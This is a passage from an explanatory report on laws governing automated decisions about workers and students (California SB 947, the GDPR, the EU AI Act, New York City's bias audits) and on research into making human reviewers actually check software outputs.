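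The Act doesn't define "primarily". Suppose a company gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two other factors, a supervisor's rating and attendance, 30% each. The company must corroborate the score and send the notice if "primarily" means the largest factor, but need do neither if it means more than half. Courts or the state's Labor Commissioner will have to decide which meaning applies. Until then, each employer initially decides for itself whether the rules apply.

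Corroboration may also be easy. The reviewer can use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files or witness interviews, any of which might reveal a broken scanner. But the Act also lets her use the data from which the tool produced its output. If she opens the packer's log and finds 25 minutes without a scan, she has corroborated the software's figure without learning the cause. A careful reviewer might call the log "incomplete" and refuse to use it, but only if she already suspects something is missing.

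The Act covers public and private employers of any size (CDF Labor Law, 2026). It doesn't regulate hiring decisions, and National Law Review reports that it excludes gig workers. A union can waive it in a collective agreement that provides other protection from algorithmic management.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act, and workers can sue on the state's behalf under another California law, the Private Attorneys General Act. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and courts can issue injunctions and award punitive damages and legal fees. However, National Law Review notes that workers can't recover lost wages or compensation for distress under the Act.

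The earlier drafts were stronger. They would have given workers a copy of up to 12 months of their data instead of a description, let them sue for damages, and required the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law. The final version only permits the Commissioner to enforce it.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025, which would have made employers notify workers before using automated decision tools for a wide range of decisions. He considered the advance notice too burdensome, according to *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. His objection has some force, because workers would soon stop reading notices if every company sent one about every scheduling program. A notice after a dismissal reaches fewer people and gives them more reason to read it, but it comes too late for a packer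 to warn anyone that her scanner is unreliable.

California's privacy regulations cover some of what SB 947 leaves out, including hiring and independent contractors. They apply to larger businesses that use technology to replace human decision-making, and those already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. A business is exempt from these rules if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

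This is the clearest definition of human involvement in any of the American laws discussed here. A recruiter who only glances at the red scores would not meet it, because she doesn't analyse anything. Her employer would then have to tell applicants about the tool before using it, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out or appeal to a person. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce these duties, and applicants can't sue over them.

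### What an explanation must contain

Workers can't challenge a score if they don't know what went into it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, but companies and courts disagreed about how much information that required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment that largely settled the question.

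A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too poor. When she asked why, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that she had a right to understand which of her personal data the assessment had used and how it had produced the result.

A formula or a full list of the software's steps would not satisfy this right, because most people couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For a packer, that might be "you would have stayed above the limit with 20 fewer idle minutes in March". She could then reply that her scanner was broken for 25 of her idle minutes that month. "Your productivity was 4% too low" would give her nothing to check,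 even though it also describes how a different figure would have changed the result.

A company may not withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. This gives people more protection than Houston's teachers had.

This right still applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act should narrow that gap, because it covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the decision. Anyone seriously affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 depends on the Act's high-risk category, so employees will probably get little use from it before December 2027.

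### New York City's bias audits

An explanation of a single decision can't show that a tool rejects women more often than men. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, therefore bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

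The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, which are central to Mobley's case against Workday. It also doesn't test accuracy, and a tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

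Few employers seem to have published an audit or a notice. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and his colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other 373 employers may not all have broken the law, because some may not have used an automated decision tool. New York City's rules also exclude tools that carry less weight than other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is exempt, so outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are breaking the law.

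Employers also have a reason to decide that they are exempt. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 gives useful evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for disparate impact, whereas publishing nothing risks a fine only if the city notices. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

The city rarely did. A December 2025 audit by the New York state comptroller found that the department that enforces the law had received two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about these tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place.

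The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, because to complain, an applicant would have to know that a tool had screened her, that the law required an audit, and that the employer had not published one. Hardly anyone has tested what happens when employers carry out audits and regulators read them, so the results don't show that audits are useless.

### Colorado, Illinois and Connecticut

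Colorado passed the first broad state law on these tools in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops much of the original's emphasis on using risk assessments to prevent discrimination. It requires organisations to tell people when a tool plays a material part in an important decision. If the result is unfavourable, the organisation must explain it, let the person correct wrong data and, where practicable, offer a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

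Illinois regulates these tools through discrimination law. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. They may not use it in a way that has a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally, or use postcodes as a substitute for race. Illinois doesn't require a human reviewer, but people can complain to the state's human rights department and then go to court.

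Connecticut's law, also passed in 2026, mainly requires employers to disclose their use of these tools in employment decisions, starting in October 2027. Employers also can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software.

The table compares the main laws.

| Law | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Serious decision made solely by software | Avoid it unless an exception applies | Data protection authorities, courts | May 2018 |
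| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Serious decision without meaningful human involvement | Inform, listen, offer human intervention | ICO, courts | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses at work and in education | Human oversight, explanation | National authorities | December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Restricting or closing a worker's account | Human decision, written reasons, review | National authorities, courts | December 2026, once in national law |
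| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based "primarily" on a tool | Corroboration, notice | Labor Commissioner, prosecutors | July 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Serious decision without human involvement | Notice, access, opt-out or appeal | Privacy agency, attorney general | January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Tool that weighs heavily in hiring or promotion | Yearly bias audit, notice | City worker protection department | July 2023 |
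| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI in employment decisions | Notice, no discriminatory effect | Human rights department, courts | January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tool that materially influences a serious decision | Notice, explanation, human review | Attorney general | January 2027 |

### Which laws reach schools and universities

European data protection law protects students as well as workers. If a university expelled someone on a detector's score alone, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply in the EU, and its replacement would apply in Britain. In England, the exam regulator bans AI as the sole marker, although the general law would allow automated marking with safeguards.

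The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that decides admissions, evaluates learning or monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests. This clearly covers remote exam monitoring. It may not cover an AI-text detector used on coursework, because coursework isn't obviously a "test". Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that infer students' or employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so monitoring software in the EU is not allowed to flag a student for looking nervous.

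American students have much less protection of this sort. SB 947 covers California's school districts, community colleges and state universities, but only as employers. It would help a teacher whose district dismissed her primarily because of a value-added score, but not a pupil who received a wrong mark. California's privacy rules cover admissions and expulsions, but they apply only to businesses, which excludes public universities and most non-profit ones. Colorado's law covers important decisions about access to education.

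An American student accused of cheating therefore usually has to rely on older rules about fair procedure, which apply whatever kind of software the university used. Public institutions must respect due process, which was the basis of the Houston teachers' claim. Private universities generally have to follow their own published procedures, which helped Orion Newby in his case against Adelphi.

### Forty dismissals in 20 minutes

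Suppose monitoring software at a warehouse flags 40 packers for dismissal. A manager opens the list at 9:00 and has approved all 40 dismissals by 9:20, an average of 30 seconds each. He doesn't open any of the packers' files, including the file of the packer with the unreliable scanner.

Each packer has only her own dismissal letter, which may truthfully state that a manager approved the decision. Thirty seconds could be enough for one case if the manager already knew her well. The pattern appears only when someone compares the 40 approvals, and the company holds that record. A union could compare the letters but would still need the approval times, so the proof will probably have to come from a regulator or a court order.

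In an EU country, the packer has a good argument that the company breached Article 22. Uber had a more elaborate procedure and still lost on this point in three of the four Amsterdam cases. The company might reply that the dismissals were necessary for its contracts with the workers, but it would have to show why software had to make them, and still offer each packer a hearing. Under the GDPR a company must be able to show that it complied, so a lack of notes on the 40 cases would count against it. A data protection authority could fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The packer could claim compensation, but whether she gets her job back will usually depend on national employment law.

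In Britain, the approvals would probably not count as meaningful human involvement. The company would breach data protection law if it failed to tell the packers or refused them a proper human review afterwards, but the lack of human involvement alone would not make the dismissals unlawful under that law. If the company did offer a review, a dismissed packer might do better to claim unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal, which would ask whether the employer had investigated reasonably.

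Once the AI Act's duties apply, the answer under it will be less certain. The manager may have the training and authority that Article 26 requires but not have used them. The packer's case would be stronger if the software's instructions required reviewers to open each file, because employers must follow the maker's instructions. She could complain to the national authority and ask for an explanation under Article 86, but the Act itself doesn't provide for compensation.

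If the 40 were couriers for a platform in a country that has adopted the Platform Work Directive, the company could point out that a human made each decision. A court might accept that, since the directive doesn't define how much thought a decision requires. But each courier would be entitled to written reasons and, if they asked for a review, a reply within two weeks. If all 40 asked, the 20 minutes the manager spent would come under some scrutiny.

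In California after July 2027, the company would have breached SB 947, because the manager corroborated nothing. The packer would have trouble finding this out, because she gets a notice only if the company accepts that it relied primarily on the software, and a company that believes its manager made the decisions won't send one. If the case reaches court and she can show that the company used a tool, the company must prove that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. But the clause that puts this burden on the company applies when a tool made a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision and omits the word "termination", so an employer could argue that it doesn't cover dismissals.

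The penalty would be $20,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. A one-hour review of each case, at $50 an hour, would have cost $2,000. Skipping the reviews therefore saves money on average if fewer than one in ten violations leads to a penalty, leaving aside punitive damages and legal fees. New York's experience with Local Law 144 suggests such a low rate is quite possible. Most of the penalty would go to the state, and none of it would replace the packer's wages.

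In Illinois, no law would require the manager to open the files. But pregnant packers could seek lost pay or their jobs back if the software had flagged them far more often than others. In much of the United States, a dismissed worker's best remedy is to prove discrimination, not that nobody reviewed her case. The packer with the faulty scanner has no such claim if the fault was unrelated to a trait the law protects, such as pregnancy.

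The company could also improve its legal position without improving the decisions. The manager could spread the same 40 approvals over a week, open each log for a minute and copy its idle time into a note, such as the packer's 25 minutes without a scan. This would leave a record that looks like corroboration.

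## Ways to organise review so that people keep checking

The manager who approved 40 dismissals in 20 minutes could leave a better record without checking more carefully. To make him check, his employer would have to change what he sees, when he sees it and how many cases he gets. Researchers, exam boards and airports have tried several ways to do this, each addressing a different reason reviewers miss mistakes.

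### Deciding before seeing the score

The reviewer first reads the file without the tool's output, so that its score can't anchor her initial decision. She records that decision and how sure she is, then sees the output and makes a final decision. Experiments on advice often use this sequence, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that comparing the two decisions shows how much a person relies on the AI.

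If a lecturer suspects an essay after a detector has flagged it, nobody can tell whether she would have suspected it without the flag. To avoid this kind of ambiguity, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) asked people to choose before they saw a recommendation. A misconduct panel could likewise give more weight to a suspicion the lecturer wrote down before opening the detector's report.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. But committing to an answer may make people reluctant to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The surer people were of their first answer, the less often they adopted the AI's, even after the analysis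 allowed for which answer was right. Only 27 people took part, and the analysis was exploratory.

The main drawback of having reviewers form an opinion before they see the tool's score is the time it takes. A reviewer who checks 50 drivers' accounts flagged for fraud each day, at six minutes each, needs five hours. That may be reasonable when deciding whether to close an account, but no recruiter can do the same for 10,000 applicants. An employer could instead hide the score on a random tenth of the files. This would keep reviewers in practice and show how well they do without the tool, but it wouldn't protect the people in the other nine-tenths.

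### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function interrupts the decision itself, unlike a bias test taken before the work begins, which had an uncertain effect in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca and her colleagues applied the idea to AI advice.

The researchers showed 199 people online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table combines the last three designs because the researchers found no significant differences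 between them.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. It didn't improve their overall results. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forced thinking and 72% without it, so they probably rejected some good advice too. An employer that cares equally about both kinds of mistake would gain nothing. The method is more attractive where following a wrong output is much worse than rejecting a right one, for example when an honest driver would lose his account.

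Participants found the forced designs more complex. The benefit also seemed larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, so the method may be least useful to the reviewers who need it most. If Marta has 50 cases a day, a 30-second wait on each would take 25 minutes, and she could spend that time looking at her phone.

Newer studies give people a task during the interruption. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the idea to writing with AI, but warns that too much interruption can tire people and make their work worse. None of these experiments tested recruiters or teachers.

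### Explanations and confidence levels

An explanation should help a reviewer spot a bad reason for a score, such as a gap in employment. Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested this in *Explained, yet misunderstood* with 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated a dashboard that a software company had advertised. Without giving a reason, it ranked a candidate first although her skills matched the job less well than those of people below her. Each manager assessed this version and then one with an added explanation.

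The managers rated the explained versions as more helpful and trustworthy, but mostly didn't understand them better. The researchers tested understanding by asking managers to mark five statements about the dashboard as true, false or impossible to tell. Among those who knew least about AI, a "what if?" explanation lowered the average from 2.9 correct answers to 2.4. The EU's top court suggested that this type of explanation might be enough for people refused credit. Managers who rated their knowledge of AI highly improved from 2.0 to 3.4 when they saw which features mattered most, but that group had started unusually low, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

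The study measured understanding, not whether managers accepted bad recommendations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested acceptance more directly by having tutors and members of the public make decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. People without AI made fewer mistakes on the same questions. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference.

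Explanations can even increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which this happened. In one study it cites, people trusted a recommendation more although its explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

The evidence on whether it helps to show people the software's confidence level is mixed. *First Impressions* cites an experiment on house prices in which showing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. In the meal experiment, a warning that the AI was unsure had no measurable advantage over an explanation alone. Confidence levels may be more useful for choosing which cases a person must decide, as Texas does with essays, but this misses the cases where the software is confident and wrong.

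### Reading a sample of the rejected files

All of these methods assume that a reviewer opens the file, so the employer has to search for any files that a filter has hidden. If the hospital group reads a random 50 of its 900 rejected files, it should mix them with 50 from the shortlist. Otherwise the recruiter would know that the software had rejected every candidate in the pile, even with the scores removed. She would pick the people worth interviewing from the mixed pile, and the employer would interview them.

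A sample of 50 is better at revealing a serious problem than at ruling one out. Even if the recruiter found nobody suitable in it, the 900 rejected applicants could plausibly include about 50 suitable people. Combining the samples from 20 similar vacancies would give 1,000 rejected files. If 44 of those applicants were suitable, the true share among all rejected applicants would probably lie between 3% and 6%. At five minutes a file, reading them would take about 83 hours, or a little over four hours per vacancy.

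In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to document how they choose the sample for such tests, its size and how many errors they will tolerate. The best evidence from hiring concerns rejections by humans rather than software. In Cowgill's experiment, the company found good engineers by interviewing people its human screeners would have rejected. An employer could use the same method to find out whom its software wrongly rejects.

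### A second reader who hasn't seen the first decision

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but only if she reaches her own view. If two reviewers each miss 40% of the software's errors and their mistakes are independent, only 16% of the errors will get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and simply agrees, 40% will. Uber required two employees to agree before it closed a driver's account, but both may have simply accepted the same fraud report.

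In a blind second review, two people assess the same case without seeing each other's decision, and ideally without seeing the software's score. If their decisions differ by more than a set amount, a senior colleague decides. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) says that some English exam boards have two people mark the same answer, although most use a cheaper check described below.

In Aka and Palikot's hiring experiments, the managers who held the final interviews couldn't see the AI's reports and didn't know how the company had shortlisted each candidate. This kept their assessments independent, but the researchers didn't compare these managers with others who had seen the reports, so the benefit of hiding the reports is unknown. Reading every file twice also doubles the work, so it is easier to justify for 40 dismissals than for 10,000 applications.

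### Smaller caseloads and reasons for both decisions

None of this works unless the reviewer has enough time. If Marta has 50 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, full checks take five hours, which leaves time for seven overrides at 20 minutes each. With 100 cases, she can't finish the checks. The smaller caseload requires twice as many reviewers, and it helps only if her manager doesn't fill the spare time with other work.

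*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, and that little is known about how their performance changes over time. A 2018 newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners under a heavy workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Their performance at first fell by only 2%, and reading a driver's file is different from watching a stream of bags, so an employer can't work out from these figures what limit to set.

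Marta also needs to be able to override the software without being worse off for it. Green notes that some American agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, and calls for research on whether this helps. It could easily do harm, since it makes agreeing with the software easier than overriding it. A fairer rule would require one sentence whether she agrees or overrides, naming a fact in the file that supports her decision. At two minutes each, 50 sentences would take 100 minutes a day. The platform could cut this to 20 minutes by requesting a reason in a random fifth of cases, after she has decided.

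The reviewer may start pasting in the same sentence every time, so somebody has to read what she writes. A larger problem remains even if agreeing with the software takes as much paperwork as overriding it. Her manager still hears about nearly every fraudster she lets through but few of the honest drivers she removes. The log of overrides that the ICO expects won't include those drivers, because she agreed with the software about them.

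### Planted errors

Marta's employer can find out how many such mistakes she misses by planting some. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows her whether the threat was planted, and it records any planted threat she misses.

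Planted threats also help screeners stay attentive, because they give them something to find more often. Planted errors should do the same for a reviewer whose software is nearly always right.

Exam boards use a similar method to check human markers. Before marking starts, senior examiners agree marks for some real answers. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that the boards then mix these "seeds" into an examiner's work without telling her which they are. If her mark is very different from the agreed one, the board may stop her from marking until she has retrained, and may check her earlier work. Most examiners are current or former teachers, so many teachers already work under this system, although it checks their marking, not their supervision of software.

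The results are easy to overinterpret. A 95% interval is calculated so that, over many such tests, it would contain the reviewer's true catch rate at least 95% of the time.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 35% to 97% |
| 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |

If Marta catches six out of ten, she may be missing nearly three-quarters of the software's errors or only about one in eight. The test size in the first row is realistic. According to *Marking of examination scripts*, the Welsh exam board WJEC has examiners mark eight seeds per question. A board has other checks, but eight results are too few to rank examiners by.

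Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. They needed about 100 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores came from real differences between them. For decisions that affect a screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. At one planted case a day, Marta would need about ten months to review that many. An employer can learn about a whole team much sooner. If ten reviewers get ten planted errors each and catch 60 of the 100, the team's average is probably between 50% and 70%, though ten errors are too few to tell whether Marta is above or below it.

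Screeners who caught more planted images also did better when testers carried real prohibited items through security. But they scored higher on the planted images than on the real items, and some planted images look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes items that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle. A planted driver's file with an impossible route would be just as easy to spot.

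The employer must also include cases where the software is right, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch every planted error. The employer needs a safeguard so that approving a planted case doesn't send a real driver a dismissal email. Somebody also has to know the correct answer to each case, which is possible for a broken scanner or a wrong date on a résumé, but much harder for an applicant whose future performance nobody can observe.

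### Which methods have evidence from hiring or teaching

| Method | Evidence from recruiters, managers or teachers | Evidence from other work |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | None in the studies above | Online experiments |
| Forced pauses | None in the studies above | Online experiments, medicine |
| Explanations | HR managers, tutors | Many laboratory tasks |
| Sampling rejected files | Indirect, from a company hiring engineers | – |
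| Blind second review | Used in exam marking and one hiring trial, without a comparison | – |
| Caseload limits | None in the studies above | Airport screening |
| Reasons for both decisions | None in the studies above | Proposed as a forcing function |
| Planted errors | Used to check exam markers | Airport screening |

Explanations have been the most popular remedy with policymakers and have been studied most directly, but the findings are discouraging. There is good evidence that planted errors measure reviewers' performance, but weaker evidence that they improve it.

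### Green's case for testing first

Ben Green argues that governments have relied on human review without showing that it works. He examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concludes that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise. He cites one exception, in Pennsylvania, where staff using a child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors.

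If Green is right, requiring human review can do harm by making a faulty tool seem safe enough to use and by shifting blame from the officials who chose it to the employees who operate it. In one of his examples, Austria's public employment service had an algorithm for assessing job seekers, which it praised as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the agency called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

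Green would require an agency to justify a tool before using it. The agency would first ask whether the decision suits an algorithm. Where fixed rules are enough, a reliable tool could mostly decide alone. People should decide alone where the tool is unreliable and the decision needs individual judgement. In all other cases, people should decide without the tool unless experiments show that it helps them.

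The agency would then test people and software together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests test groups for hiring tools, including recruiters working alone, recruiters given a bare recommendation and recruiters given a recommendation with reasons linked to evidence. The agency would measure how long they take, how many of the tool's errors they correct and how serious the remaining errors are. Finally, it would publish its case, seek approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring reviewers afterwards.

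One objection to these tests is their cost. Paying 120 recruiters $50 an hour for a two-hour test would cost $12,000, plus the cost of designing the test. A supermarket chain could afford that, but a single school probably couldn't. The software company could run one test for all its customers, although Green warns that people's responses depend on how each organisation sets up the tool. He also says that tests with the public can be quick and low-stakes, which could reduce some of the cost, but professionals would still need to be tested.

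Delaying a new tool to test it can also hurt people. If recruiters wrongly reject 40 of every 100 suitable applicants and the tool would reject only 30, ten more people in every 100 miss out while the test runs. Green's rule requires evidence for the new method but lets the old one continue without any. It helps to include recruiters working without the tool in the test, because this measures the existing method too. The EDPS (2026), the EU's own data protection supervisor, recommends matching the strength of oversight to the risk, so an employer could reserve the full procedure for decisions such as dismissal.

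Green wrote about governments, and a private employer has no elected body to approve its plans. The employer could ask a union or works council to approve them, but workers without either would have to trust the employer's own test.

### Doing without the tool

Green advises abandoning a tool that nobody can fix. Amazon did roughly this with the experimental system that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". It dropped the project instead of relying on recruiters to catch any bias its engineers had missed.

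Amazon could probably withdraw the tool easily, because it was experimental and the company still had its recruiters. An employer that has cut its recruitment staff after buying software would find it much harder to stop using it. Withdrawing a tool can also bring bad publicity. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, names Amazon among companies whose reputations suffered over biased algorithms, so other employers may prefer to abandon a tool quietly.

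The decision to give up a tool also depends on what would replace it. Australian Catholic University could abandon its AI detector because lecturers can question students about their work. Without its software, the supermarket chain would still have 10,000 applications and time to read only 1,000. If it chose those 1,000 by lottery, they would include about 100 of the 1,000 suitable applicants, compared with 600 under the software. The geography graduate with the old phone would have a one-in-ten chance that someone read her application, instead of none, but most of the other suitable applicants would be worse off.
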